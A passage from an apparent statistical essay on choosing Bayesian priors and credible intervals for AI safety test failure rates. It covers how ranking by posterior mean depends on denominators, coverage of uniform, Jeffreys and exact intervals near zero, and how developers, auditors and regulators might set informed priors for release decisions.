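| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,812 | 36.1% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2,613 | 36.9% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4,283 | 60.8% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,082 | 19.3% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,069 | 19.6% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
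| o1-mini | 3,093 | 63.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4,287 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The choice of denominator changes the order a great deal. Claude 3 Sonnet has the lowest failure rate on all questions but only the fifth lowest on attempted ones, while o1-preview moves from fifth to first. With over a thousand attempts per model and failure rates above 50%, a default prior has almost no influence on the estimates and does not change the order. The Jeffreys prior moves the estimates even less than the uniform prior, and Beta(0.1, 9.9) lowers none of them by more than 0.8 percentage points. A prior consisting only of imagined correct answers would need about 400 of them before any two models changed places.

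Counting abstentions as non-failures keeps the denominators equal, so the order-preservation result applies, but a model that never answers then gets a perfect score. Excluding abstentions can give results that look just as odd. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were told how their answers would be scored. Under one scoring rule, the open model OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of 200 questions and got the other 24 wrong, so its failure rate was 12% of all questions and 100% of attempted ones. A reader needs both figures. Vectara's leaderboard, which measures how often models make things up when they summarise articles, lists an answer rate next to the hallucination rate.

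Discarding unreadable responses can leave very few results to score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks and found that on one of them, software could extract an answer from only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both answers were correct, so the benchmark's method gave Gemma-4 a score of 100%. If we treat this as 0 failures in 2 tests, the posterior mean failure rate is 25% under the uniform prior and 17% under the Jeffreys prior. A competitor with 100 wrong answers in 1,000 would rank behind Gemma-4 by raw failure rate but ahead of it under either prior. Either prior therefore improves the ranking, but neither accounts for the discarded responses. If unreadable responses count as failures, Gemma-4's failure rate is 99.8%.

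In a safety test, a model's behavior can determine how many of its responses the evaluator scores. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured harm only in answers that models gave after calling a tool. In one experiment, the number of scored answers ranged from 10 for Llama 3.1 8B in one condition to 251 for Qwen 2.5 3B in another. Suppose neither model had given a harmful answer in those two conditions. Under the uniform prior, the posteriors would be Beta(1, 11) and Beta(1, 252), and the probability that Qwen is safer would be 252/263, or 96%. Under the Jeffreys prior, it would be 87%. An evaluator with a 95% rule would therefore declare Qwen safer under the uniform prior but not under the Jeffreys prior. Declaring a winner here would be a distortion, because neither model has failed and Qwen would win because it used its tools more often.

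When the failure rate is near zero, discarding even a few responses can noticeably change the estimate. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how models respond to the same safety facts in different formats, lost two of 900 responses in one condition. Recoding the two both ways changed no conclusion. But if the other 898 responses had contained no failures, counting the two lost ones as failures would have roughly tripled the estimate under a uniform prior, from 1/900 (0.11%) to 3/902 (0.33%).

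Results are also rarely discarded at random. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents act under risk, uses a separate denominator for each metric. Some of its results are missing because providers' safety filters reacted to sensitive scenarios. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), each of eight models received 1,441 calls, but the share of valid answers on the scored calls ranged from 37% for Hermes to over 97% for five of the models. Claude refused 18% of the scored calls. The study classified every response before scoring because it treated refusals as evidence that should stay in the data.

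Scoring every missing response as a failure keeps the counts equal, but it treats different outcomes as the same. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, gave zero marks to all 860 failed generations in a run of 36,227 responses. Safety guardrails caused 47 of these failures, all from Anthropic's Fable. On a test of harmful requests, a blocked response would normally count as a success, so an evaluator who copied LALA's rule would penalise a model for its safeguards.

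The last common cause is a table assembled from different reports. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* puts its own results on 200 questions next to results quoted from another paper, which used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and a different grader, and warns readers that this is not a replication. With failure rates near zero, such a table would be very sensitive to the prior. If one model had no failures in 200 tests and another had ten in 4,326, the uniform estimates would be 0.50% and 0.25%, the Jeffreys estimates 0.249% and 0.243%, and the neutral estimates 0.17% and 0.24%. The second model would rank as safer under the uniform and Jeffreys priors, but not under the neutral prior.

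Readers can check whether a default prior changes the ranking if a paper publishes its counts. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that AI agents read, tested five of its 19 models on only some of the attacks, but its main table lists the number of attack runs for each model.

### Separate priors and other kinds of score

Giving each model its own prior can change the ranking even when both models take the same number of tests. Suppose a developer's new model fails one test in 100 and a competitor's model fails none in 100. With a uniform prior for both, the estimated failure rates are 1.96% and 0.98%. The developer might argue that its previous model passed 1,000 tests without a failure and use that record as the prior for the new one. That prior is Beta(1, 1001), which gives a posterior of Beta(2, 1100) and lowers the new model's estimate to 0.18%, less than a fifth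 of the competitor's. Whether this is fair depends on how closely the new model resembles the old one, and the 100 new tests provide very little evidence of that.

If models are ranked by a weighted score over several outcomes, a default prior can't change the ranking as long as the weights, number of trials and prior are the same for every model, because the prior then changes every score by the same linear formula. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* scores the SimpleQA results as the percentage of correct answers minus a penalty for each wrong one. Doubling the penalty moves o1-preview from first place to fifth, but a shared prior could not cause that drop if the penalty stayed the same.

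Nonlinear scores have no such guarantee when every prompt has a separate prior. One example is the number of prompts above a reliability threshold. Another is the chance that an attacker gets an answer within eight attempts, averaged over all prompts. Suppose two models each give ten responses to each of 100 prompts:

- Model A fails all ten times on one prompt and never on the others.
- Model B fails once on each of two prompts and never on the others.

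If we use the observed rates, an attacker with eight attempts always succeeds on A's bad prompt, so A's average is 1.00%. On each of B's two bad prompts, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so B's average is 1.14% and A looks safer. With a uniform prior for every prompt, the chance of at least one successful attack in eight attempts is 1 − 11/19, or 42%, on a prompt with no observed failures and 68% on a prompt with one. The averages become 42.7% for A and 42.6% for B, so B looks safer, even though the models took identical tests and shared the same prior. Both estimates are also far too high, for the same reason that separate priors inflate a benchmark-wide rate.

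### How sure the order is

A prior can change the evaluator's confidence in a ranking even when it cannot change the ranking itself. Suppose A has no failures and B has one in the same number of tests. With a uniform prior and large n, A's expected number of failures has a Gamma distribution with shape 1, like a random waiting time. B's has shape 2, like the sum of two such waiting times. A is less safe than B if its waiting time is longer than B's two combined. It has a 1/2 chance of outlasting the first and, if it does, a 1/2 chance of also outlasting the second, so the probability that A is safer is 1 − 1/2 × 1/2, or 75%.

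For a Beta(a, b) prior with small a and b, the general formula for x failures against x + 1 is

1/2 + Γ(a + x + 1/2)/(2√π · Γ(a + x + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With x = 0 and the Jeffreys prior, this is 1/2 + 1/π, or 82%. As a approaches zero, it approaches 100%.

| Failures, A and B | Uniform | Jeffreys | Beta(0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75.0% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
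| 0 and 2 | 87.5% | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| 0 and 4 | 96.9% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 68.8% | 71.2% | 74.1% |
| 10 and 11 | 58.4% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

If model A has no failures, a rule that requires a 95% posterior probability that A is safer than model B needs four failures from B under the uniform prior, three under the Jeffreys prior, two under Beta(0.1, 0.1), and only one under a prior close enough to Haldane's. One failure is too little evidence for near-certainty, because if the models are equally safe, it is as likely to come from either. The near-certainty arises because A's posterior concentrates near zero and B's doesn't. An exact frequentist test, which calculates how often equally safe models would produce a split at least this uneven against B, gives 50% for one failure against none and needs five against none to fall below 5%.

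On HealMed, both default priors rank Gemini 3 Flash, o4-mini and GPT-5.4 in that order, from fewest refusals to most, but the ranking is far from certain. An evaluator who treated all 3,600 responses as independent could be 75% to 82% sure that Gemini 3 Flash refuses less often than o4-mini, and about 70% sure that o4-mini refuses less often than GPT-5.4. Only GPT-4o, with 16 refusals, has a refusal rate clearly different from the others.

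These probabilities also assume independent priors for the two models' failure rates. Two versions of the same model probably have similar rates, and a prior that reflected this would pull both estimates towards a common value and change the probabilities again.

### What tests on mathematics show about ranking

The most detailed study of ranking by posterior mean is *Don’t Pass@k*, which Mohsen Hariri and colleagues published at ICLR 2026. They wanted to replace Pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. They ran language models 80 times on each of 30 questions from four mathematics competitions, gave every question a uniform prior and ranked the models by the average posterior mean. They then measured how closely rankings from fewer trials agreed with the ranking from all 80, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite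 ones.

With ten trials per question, τ was above 0.90 on all four competitions. In a comparison of 11 models, the ranking settled after an average of 44 trials on HMMT'25 and 27 on BrUMO'25, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of Pass@k. On AIME'25, it did not settle within 80 trials.

Every model answered the same questions the same number of times, so the uniform prior ranked them exactly as average accuracy does, and none of this improvement comes from the prior. The study is good evidence for ranking models by average accuracy instead of Pass@k, but it provides no evidence that a uniform prior ranks them better than no prior.

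The Bayesian calculation does add a measure of confidence. For two models with posterior means μ and μ′ and standard deviations σ and σ′, the researchers compute

z = |μ − μ′|/√(σ² + σ′²)

and convert z to a probability with the normal curve. If neighbouring models fall below a chosen z, they share a rank. At the 95% level, 20 models occupied only 11 to 14 distinct ranks, depending on the competition. In a simulation with known success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 trials per question put the two models in the right order 83.7% of the time, and reaching about 95% took 199 trials.

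All the simulated models had average success rates between 23% and 75%, so the required sample sizes don't apply to a model that refuses nearly every harmful request. Near zero, a gap of 1.3 percentage points is easy to see with 80 trials on each of 30 questions. In those 2,400 responses, a model with a 0.1% failure rate would fail about two times and one with a 1.4% rate about 34 times. But models with rates of 0.05% and 0.1% would fail about once and twice, a difference too small to rank them reliably.

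The normal curve also fits badly near zero. The researchers justify it for a large number of questions, but it would mislead an evaluator who applied it to one pooled failure rate. When one model fails 0 of 100 tests and another fails 1 of 100, the normal curve puts the probability that the first is safer at 72% instead of the correct 75% under the uniform prior, and at 76% instead of 82% under the Jeffreys prior. Under Beta(0.01, 0.01) it gives 84% instead of 99%, which hides how extreme that prior is.

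Using the method as intended, with a separate prior for each prompt, causes a different problem. Suppose two models each give ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and the only failure is one response from the second model. The method gives a 53% probability that the first model is safer, compared with 75% if the evaluator pools each model's 1,000 responses under one uniform prior. The 100 separate priors add so much uncertainty that the failure barely affects the comparison.

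*Don't Pass@k* also tested priors based on results from earlier versions of the models. In simulations with eight synthetic models, these priors improved the ranking when the new versions had only a few trials. But with 16 earlier results per question, the ranking eventually became worse than with a uniform prior, because the old results outweighed the new ones.

In their follow-up, Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models and the same four competitions. One method built each model's prior from a single greedy run. With one random trial per question, this prior reduced the variation in the rankings by 16% to 52%. It gave the best agreement with the reference ranking on three competitions but didn't help on HMMT'25, the hardest. With all four competitions pooled, it lowered τ from 0.865 to 0.786. The researchers attribute the prior's bias to disagreement between greedy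 and random answers.

Greedy decoding and random sampling can also give different results on safety tests, as Longjohn and colleagues found with GPT-4o mini's refusals. If a model gives unsafe answers mainly under random sampling, a prior built from greedy runs would therefore make it look safer than it is, and it could rank above a model that fails less often in use.

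## Which prior gives intervals that contain very small true rates?

An evaluator who doesn't accept a default prior as a belief can still judge the intervals it produces. The usual measure is coverage, how often the interval contains the true rate over repeated evaluations. After 100 tests without a failure, the ordinary 95% interval under the uniform prior starts at 0.025%. If a model's true failure rate is 0.01%, that interval doesn't contain it, and neither does the interval for any other result, since those all start higher. Yet averaged over all true rates from 0% to 100%, these intervals have a coverage of exactly 95%.

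### Coverage at one rate and coverage on average

For one fixed failure rate θ, coverage is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain θ:

C(θ) = sum of P(x | θ) over every x whose interval contains θ

Suppose the true rate is 1% and the evaluator runs 100 tests and uses central 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. Under the uniform prior, the intervals for zero, one and two failures contain 1%, but the interval for three failures starts at 1.09%. Coverage is therefore 36.6% + 37.0% + 18.5%, or 92.1%. Under the Jeffreys prior, the interval for three failures starts at 0.85%, so it also contains 1%. This adds 6.1 percentage points, which brings coverage to 98.2%.

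Average coverage needs a second ingredient, a distribution of true rates to average over. If the true rates come from the prior π that the analyst used, the average is

∫ C(θ) π(θ) dθ = Σₓ P(x) · P(interval for x contains θ | x) = Σₓ P(x) × 0.95 = 0.95

Here P(x) is the prior predictive probability of x failures. The first step groups the cases by test result instead of by true rate. Within each group, the interval holds 95% of the posterior by definition, so the total is also 95%. This is true for any proper prior, as long as the true rates follow that prior.

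Intervals can have 95% coverage on average and still never contain some true rates. Under the uniform prior, 0.025% of true rates lie below 0.025%, so missing all of them lowers average coverage by only 0.025 percentage points. Slightly higher coverage at other rates offsets this.

### Simulations with matching and mismatched priors

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured average coverage for language model benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual standard-error interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies from the uniform distribution. For each one they simulated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, 80,000 datasets in all, and they repeated the whole experiment five times. They then compared five intervals:

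- the standard-error interval;
- the bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples;
- the central Bayesian interval under a uniform prior;
- the exact Clopper-Pearson interval;
- the Wilson interval, which keeps every rate θ that satisfies |x/n − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

The Wilson interval is calculated like the standard-error interval, but it uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed share, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when no failures occur. All five methods treat successes and failures alike, so the results also apply to failure rates.

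The standard-error and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% standard-error intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals had close to their nominal coverage even in small datasets, while the exact intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval.

The simulation is good evidence against the standard-error interval and the bootstrap. It is much weaker evidence for the uniform prior, because it drew the true rates from that prior. Apart from random noise, only a programming error could have made the Bayesian interval fail. The Wilson interval's good result is more informative because that interval uses no prior.

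The same applies to a second experiment, where the questions came in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size, but the simulation generated its data from that model.

Bowyer and colleagues tested mismatched priors in the appendix to their March 2025 preprint. They kept the uniform prior in the analysis but drew the true success rates from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100). The Bayesian intervals were too wide for small datasets, but the problem shrank quickly as the datasets grew. The researchers found much the same behaviour when they fixed the success rate at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, with 3,000 datasets for each rate.

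None of these checks covers failure rates as low as those in a modern safety test. Beta(100, 20), the mismatched distribution with the highest success rates, has a mean failure rate of 16.7% and a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, so it practically never produces a failure rate below 5%. The lowest failure rate in the fixed-rate checks is 5%, and the uniform prior does well there, with 96.6% coverage at 100 tests. The main experiment includes lower failure rates, but it draws rates uniformly, so on average only one in 100 is below 1%.

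On refusal and jailbreak tests, standard-error intervals often collapse to zero width or extend beyond 0% or 100%, as Anthropic's child-safety scores show. Bowyer and colleagues also remark that this may be rare in practice, which may be right for capability benchmarks.

### A true rate of one in 10,000

The next table extends the comparison to true rates below 5%. It gives the exact coverage of nominal 95% intervals from 100 tests, calculated from the binomial formula. The adjusted Jeffreys column uses a correction explained below.

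| True failure rate | Uniform, central | Jeffreys, central | Jeffreys, adjusted | Wilson | Exact | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 99.0% | over 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 63.3% |
| 2.5% | 96.0% | 88.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 98.7% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 87.7% |

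A model with a true failure rate of 0.01% passes all 100 tests 99% of the time, so coverage at that rate depends almost entirely on whether the interval for zero failures contains 0.01%. That interval runs from 0.025% to 3.59% under the uniform prior and from about 0.0005% to 2.47% under the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys interval starts much lower because the Jeffreys prior is much denser near zero.

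The central Jeffreys interval has the same problem at smaller true rates. It misses a rate of one in a million, or 0.0001%, every time. More tests reduce the lower limit of a central interval but never bring it to zero. After n clean tests, the lower limit is about 0.025/n with a uniform prior and about 0.0005/n with the Jeffreys prior. An evaluator with a uniform prior needs 253 clean tests before the interval contains 0.01%.

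At a true failure rate of 2.5%, the Jeffreys prior does worse than the uniform prior. A model with that rate has an 8.0% chance of passing all 100 tests, and the Jeffreys interval with no failures ends at 2.47%, just below the true rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) reports the same drop in coverage with 250 tests, where the Jeffreys interval's minimum coverage is about 88% for true rates between 1% and 99%. The binomial formula gives 87.8% at a true rate of exactly 1%. The Wilson interval's minimum over the same range is about 93%.

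Coverage near zero depends mostly on the expected number of failures, nθ, and hardly at all on θ itself. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated five million trials at a true rate of one in a million, which gives five expected failures. Coverage was 87.0% for the standard-error interval, 96.3% for Wilson and 98.0% for the exact interval. In the table above, 100 tests at a rate of 5% also give five expected failures, and coverage is nearly the same for each interval.

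### Intervals that start at zero

An evaluator can keep the same prior and still cover very small true rates by replacing the central interval with a one-sided interval that starts at zero. In 100 tests, the upper end of this interval is lowest when every test is clean, at 2.92% or 1.90% depending on the prior, so the interval always contains a true rate of 0.01%.

A highest-density interval is the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior. After a clean run, the posterior density under both priors falls steadily as the rate rises from zero, so the highest-density interval starts at zero and is the same as the one-sided interval. After a failure, the highest-density and one-sided intervals differ. With one failure in 100 tests and a uniform prior, the highest-density interval starts at about 0.04%, compared with 0.24% for the central interval. It therefore includes a true rate of 0.1%,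 which raises coverage at that rate from 90.5% to 99.5%.

Both repairs lower the upper end of the clean-run interval, so they lose some coverage at higher rates. The loss is small for the uniform prior and large for the Jeffreys prior. If the true rate is just above the one-sided bound for a clean run, the bound misses it whenever the model passes every test. For large n, the probability of this is exp(−3.00), or 5%, with the uniform prior; exp(−1.92), or 14.7%, with the Jeffreys prior; and 23% with Kerman's neutral prior, whose bound is 1.47/n.

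Because the Jeffreys prior requires fewer clean tests, it makes a wrong pass more likely. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299 tests that the exact method requires for that target, and a 14.7% chance of passing the 191 that the Jeffreys prior requires. Running more tests for a stricter target doesn't lower the 14.7%, because it doesn't depend on n. The discrepancy is smaller when failures occur. For a true rate just above the Jeffreys bound for one failure, the chance that the interval misses the true rate is 9.9%, and for two failures it is 8.6%.

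Bowyer and colleagues used central intervals in their main experiments and tested highest-density intervals as a variation. With a uniform prior and a true rate of 0.01%, central intervals contain the true rate 0% of the time, while highest-density intervals contain it 99% of the time. A reader who sees only "95% credible interval" can't tell which kind an evaluator used.

### The correction at zero failures

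*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) is the best-known comparison of these methods. Brown and colleagues first criticize the standard-error interval. At a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage rises slowly to 94.5% with 591 tests, then drops to 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because, with 592 tests, the interval for one failure ends just below 0.5%, and one failure has a 15% chance of occurring. They also show that coverage can be below 88% even when the expected number of failures is at least five, a condition under which textbooks often allow the interval.

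"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" recommends the Wilson interval or the central Jeffreys interval for up to 40 tests. For more than 40 tests, it recommends the Agresti-Coull interval because the three perform similarly and Agresti-Coull is the easiest to explain. At the 95% level, the Agresti-Coull interval adds roughly two failures and two non-failures to the data and then applies the standard-error formula.

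They found deep dips in the coverage of both the Wilson and the Jeffreys intervals when the true rate is near zero. Wilson's coverage falls to 83.8% when the true rate is just under 0.1765/n, because the model has a 16% chance of failing at least once and the Wilson interval for one failure starts just above the true rate. The central uniform interval has an even deeper dip for the same reason. Its interval for one failure starts at about 0.242/n, so coverage just below that rate is exp(−0.242), or 78.5%.

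Brown and colleagues make two kinds of correction to the Jeffreys interval. Their ordinary version already sets the lower end to zero when no failure has occurred, because coverage would otherwise fall to zero as the true rate approached zero. Their modified version also raises the upper end after a clean run to

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

and sets the lower end to zero after one failure. For 100 clean tests, the upper end rises from 2.47% to 3.62%. This removes the dip at 2.5% in the table and raises coverage at 0.1% from 90.5% to 99.5%.

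The new upper end is the exact interval's limit, and it is almost the same as the uniform prior's 3.59%. To give the Jeffreys interval good coverage near zero, Brown and colleagues had to replace the upper limit from the Jeffreys prior in the case that matters most for a safety test. In their reply to the discussion, they say they are ambivalent about the modified intervals and see no fundamental motivation for the Jeffreys correction. Evaluators who cite their article in support of the Jeffreys prior should at least state whether they use the original or the modified interval.

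### How bad it is to cover too much

The exact 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but Brown and colleagues reject it as "wastefully conservative". They want a 95% interval to contain the true rate about 95% of the time, as most statistical methods do, because the models behind those methods are only approximately true.

Several statisticians objected in the comments printed with the article. George Casella wrote that a 95% interval should contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little, and that the only drawback is a longer interval. They compared two other exact methods with the recommended intervals for 25 tests and called most of the differences in length negligible. One of those methods, which Casella developed from Blyth and Still's earlier work, gave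 shorter intervals on average than the Wilson method for true rates below 10%. Brown and colleagues replied that the exact intervals could be 8% to 10% longer than theirs, which they considered too much.

Later work has not settled this. Thulin found that the Clopper-Pearson interval generally outperforms approximate intervals adjusted so that their coverage never falls below the nominal level. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that an interval's margin of error should be judged relative to the size of the rate. By that standard, every method does badly after 100 clean tests. An exact interval from 0% to 3.62% contains a true rate of 0.01% but does not estimate it precisely, because it also contains rates more than 300 times as high.

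In a safety test, the direction of a miss matters more than the total miss rate. If the uniform prior's central interval misses a true rate of 0.01%, the model looks less safe than it is, whereas if the central Jeffreys interval misses a true rate of 2.5% after a run with no failures, the model looks safer than it is. Ordinary two-sided coverage counts these errors equally. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that two-sided intervals can miss too often at one end and too rarely at the other while the total miss rate stays close to 5%.

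An evaluator who mainly needs to avoid understating the failure rate should therefore look only at the coverage of the upper bound. By that measure, the uniform prior is much better than the Jeffreys prior for clean runs. With 100 tests and true rates up to the bound for one failure, the coverage of the uniform prior's one-sided bound never falls below 94.8%, while that of the Jeffreys bound falls to 85.3%. The exact bound guarantees 95% coverage and is only slightly higher than the uniform one. The Jeffreys bound can still be defended as a statement about the posterior, but it shouldn't be presented as a bound that holds in 95% of repeated tests. Where overestimating a rate does harm, as with Winkler and colleagues' false-positive rate in newborn screening, the evaluator needs a lower bound too.

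### Coverage is weak evidence for a belief

Malay Ghosh's comment on the article gives the theoretical argument for the Jeffreys prior's coverage. With one unknown parameter, the Jeffreys prior is the only prior whose one-sided credible bounds match their nominal coverage to a certain order of accuracy as n grows. This property, called first-order probability matching, holds for a fixed true rate. It gives little assurance of coverage near zero, where a safety evaluator lowers the target rate as the tests get larger and the expected number of failures stays at two or three. Brown and colleagues add that the property can't hold literally for yes-or-no data, because coverage keeps jumping as n and θ change. The Jeffreys interval satisfies it only after they average out the jumps.

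Ghosh himself doubts that this problem needs a matching prior. He suggests that any Beta(a, a) prior would do well, and that Beta(2, 2), which corresponds to the Agresti-Coull interval, and the Jeffreys prior seem equally good at moving the centre of the interval. But before any test, Beta(2, 2) gives a probability of 0.03% to a failure rate below 1%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 6.4%. If both priors produce acceptable intervals over most of the range, we can't use that to decide which one expresses a reasonable belief.

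The exact interval has the strongest coverage guarantee, but no single prior produces it. Its lower end is a posterior quantile under a Beta(0, 1) prior, and its upper end is a posterior quantile under a Beta(1, 0) prior. Nobody could hold both priors, because the first puts infinite weight near a failure rate of zero and the second puts infinite weight near a failure rate of one.

Brown and colleagues also explain the Jeffreys interval's performance without referring to belief. Its upper end is the exact method's upper end for half a failure fewer than the evaluator saw, and its lower end is the exact method's lower end for half a failure more. The exact interval is too wide because failures come in whole numbers, and the half failure corrects for this. This supports using the Jeffreys prior as a convention for tests with several failures. But the correction isn't based on how often AI models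 fail, so it gives Kadane no reason to accept the prior as an opinion.

Coverage is also an average over all the results the tests could give. If 1,000 models each had a failure rate of 2.5%, about 80 would pass 100 tests without a failure, and the central Jeffreys interval would miss the true rate for all 80. The method's overall coverage at that rate is 88.1%, but that figure would not help someone decide whether to release one of those 80 models.

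An evaluator who has a belief about the likely rates can use it to decide where coverage should be good. Suppose the evaluator expects rates around 0.01% and describes them with a Beta(1, 9999) distribution. With 100 tests, coverage averaged over that distribution is 7.9% for the central uniform interval and 94.2% for the central Jeffreys interval. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) uses this idea in a method that adjusts the exact interval until its average coverage under a chosen prior is 95%. For rates near zero, the resulting intervals had better coverage than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals and were shorter on average, but their coverage could be bad at rates far from those most likely under the prior. In a safety test, coverage could therefore be bad if the model fails much more often than the evaluator expected.

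## Who could state an informed prior, and how could others check it?

A developer that has tested five versions of a model knows something about the sixth that the default priors leave out. An informed prior includes that knowledge in the calculation. It also lets whoever writes it lower the reported failure rate before the first test, so outsiders need to see how the writer turned a belief into the two parameters of a Beta prior.

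### Turning a belief into two numbers

An evaluator can build a Beta prior from an expected failure rate, m, and a weight, w, the number of imagined tests that the expectation is worth:

a = m · w and b = (1 − m) · w

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* describes its priors by an expected rate and a strength because these are easier to justify than the beta parameters a and b (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

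Someone who expects a 1% failure rate and gives that expectation the weight of ten tests has a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior. If 100 tests produce no failures, the posterior is Beta(0.1, 109.9), with a mean of 0.1/110, or 0.09%. If they produce three failures, the posterior is Beta(3.1, 106.9), with a mean of 3.1/110, or 2.8%. The table compares this prior with two others that also have a mean of 1%.

| Prior | Weight | Chance of 100 clean tests, before testing | Mean after 0 in 100 | Upper 95% bound | Mean after 3 in 100 | Upper 95% bound |
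|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 10 | 78% | 0.09% | 0.53% | 2.82% | 5.80% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 100 | 50% | 0.50% | 1.49% | 2.00% | 3.85% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1,000 | 38% | 0.91% | 1.42% | 1.18% | 1.76% |

A prior with a low weight has little influence after three failures, so the estimate stays close to the observed 3%. But after a clean run, the prior with the lowest weight gives the lowest estimate, as in the contrast-agent example. Beta(0.1, 9.9) also assigns a 52% probability to a failure rate below 0.01% and an 18% probability to one above 1%, which is probably not what someone means by "about 1%, but I'm not sure".

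It is better to ask the expert two questions about results they could see: how many failures they expect in 100 tests, and how likely they think it is that there will be none. If they expect one failure, the second answer determines the prior's weight. An answer of 78% gives a weight of 10, 60% gives about 40, and 50% gives about 100. An answer below 37% is inconsistent with expecting one failure, because even a failure rate known to be exactly 1% produces no failures that often.

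*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on their distribution for a failure rate. Fitting a Beta distribution to two such points determines all the others, whether or not the expert believes them.

### A developer, an auditor and a regulator

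Suppose a release rule requires a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%, and three parties each write a prior for the same model.

The developer recorded five failures in 5,000 tests of the previous version and gives that record full weight, so its prior is Beta(5, 4995). An outside auditor accepts that failures are rare in models of this kind but gives the old record no weight, and chooses Beta(1, 99). A regulator uses a sceptical prior, one that makes the developer's claim of a failure rate below 1% less likely than not, so that the claim needs support from the new tests. The regulator's prior, Beta(2, 98), has a mean of 2% and gives the claim a 26% probability.

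| Author | Prior | Probability that θ is below 1%, before testing | After 0 in 100 | After 3 in 100 | Clean tests needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Beta(5, 4995) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0 |
| Auditor | Beta(1, 99) | 63% | 86% | 14% | 200 |
| Regulator | Beta(2, 98) | 26% | 59% | 5% | 374 |

With the developer's prior, the new model passes before anyone has tested it, and it still passes after failing three of 100 tests. The developer has a conflict of interest because it profits from the release, holds most of the evidence about earlier versions and decides how much of it to count.

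The usual reply is that a published prior can do little harm, because readers can inspect it and substitute their own. If a developer publishes a Beta(5, 4995) prior and a Beta(8, 5092) posterior, a reader can subtract the prior's parameters from the posterior's to recover the data, 3 failures and 97 non-failures, and then add the parameters of whatever Beta prior they prefer.

Readers can also check how surprising the data are under the prior. Under the developer's prior, the probability of three or more failures in 100 was about 1 in 4,000. Either something very unlikely happened or the old record is a poor guide to the new model, and a developer who kept the prior after that result would have to explain why.

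This reply works only if the developer publishes the prior and the test counts separately. Readers also can't see results that the developer left out. If the developer ran four internal evaluations of the previous version and built its prior from the best one, the published Beta(5, 4995) would not reveal this. An auditor with access to all the records could catch it. The surprise check also works only when there are failures.

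A regulator has its own incentives, because the public is more likely to blame it for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one. Under its sceptical prior, Beta(2, 98), the developer needs 374 tests without a failure, compared with 298 under the uniform prior. The extra testing seems modest, and a regulator that announced the prior in advance would treat every developer alike. But Kadane's question applies here too, because the agency may have chosen the prior as a policy without anyone there believing it. In that case, the agency should say that the prior is a policy.

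Regulators have approved safety-critical software without stating a prior. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its primary protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, so reviewers looked at the whole plant to see if a weaker requirement would be enough. They found that one in 1,000 would do, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted that figure based on evidence such as the quality of the production process and analysis of the code. Extensive statistical testing supported the figure, but only after they had licensed the reactor. Bishop and colleagues complain that nobody could say how confident the regulators had been in one in 1,000, or how confident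 they needed to be.

### When an earlier record stops applying

In this prior, the developer treats 5,000 tests of the old version as if they were tests of the new one. New training can make the old results completely uninformative about the new version. SecureBio's two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra behaved so differently that a long test record on either would have been useless as a prior for the other.

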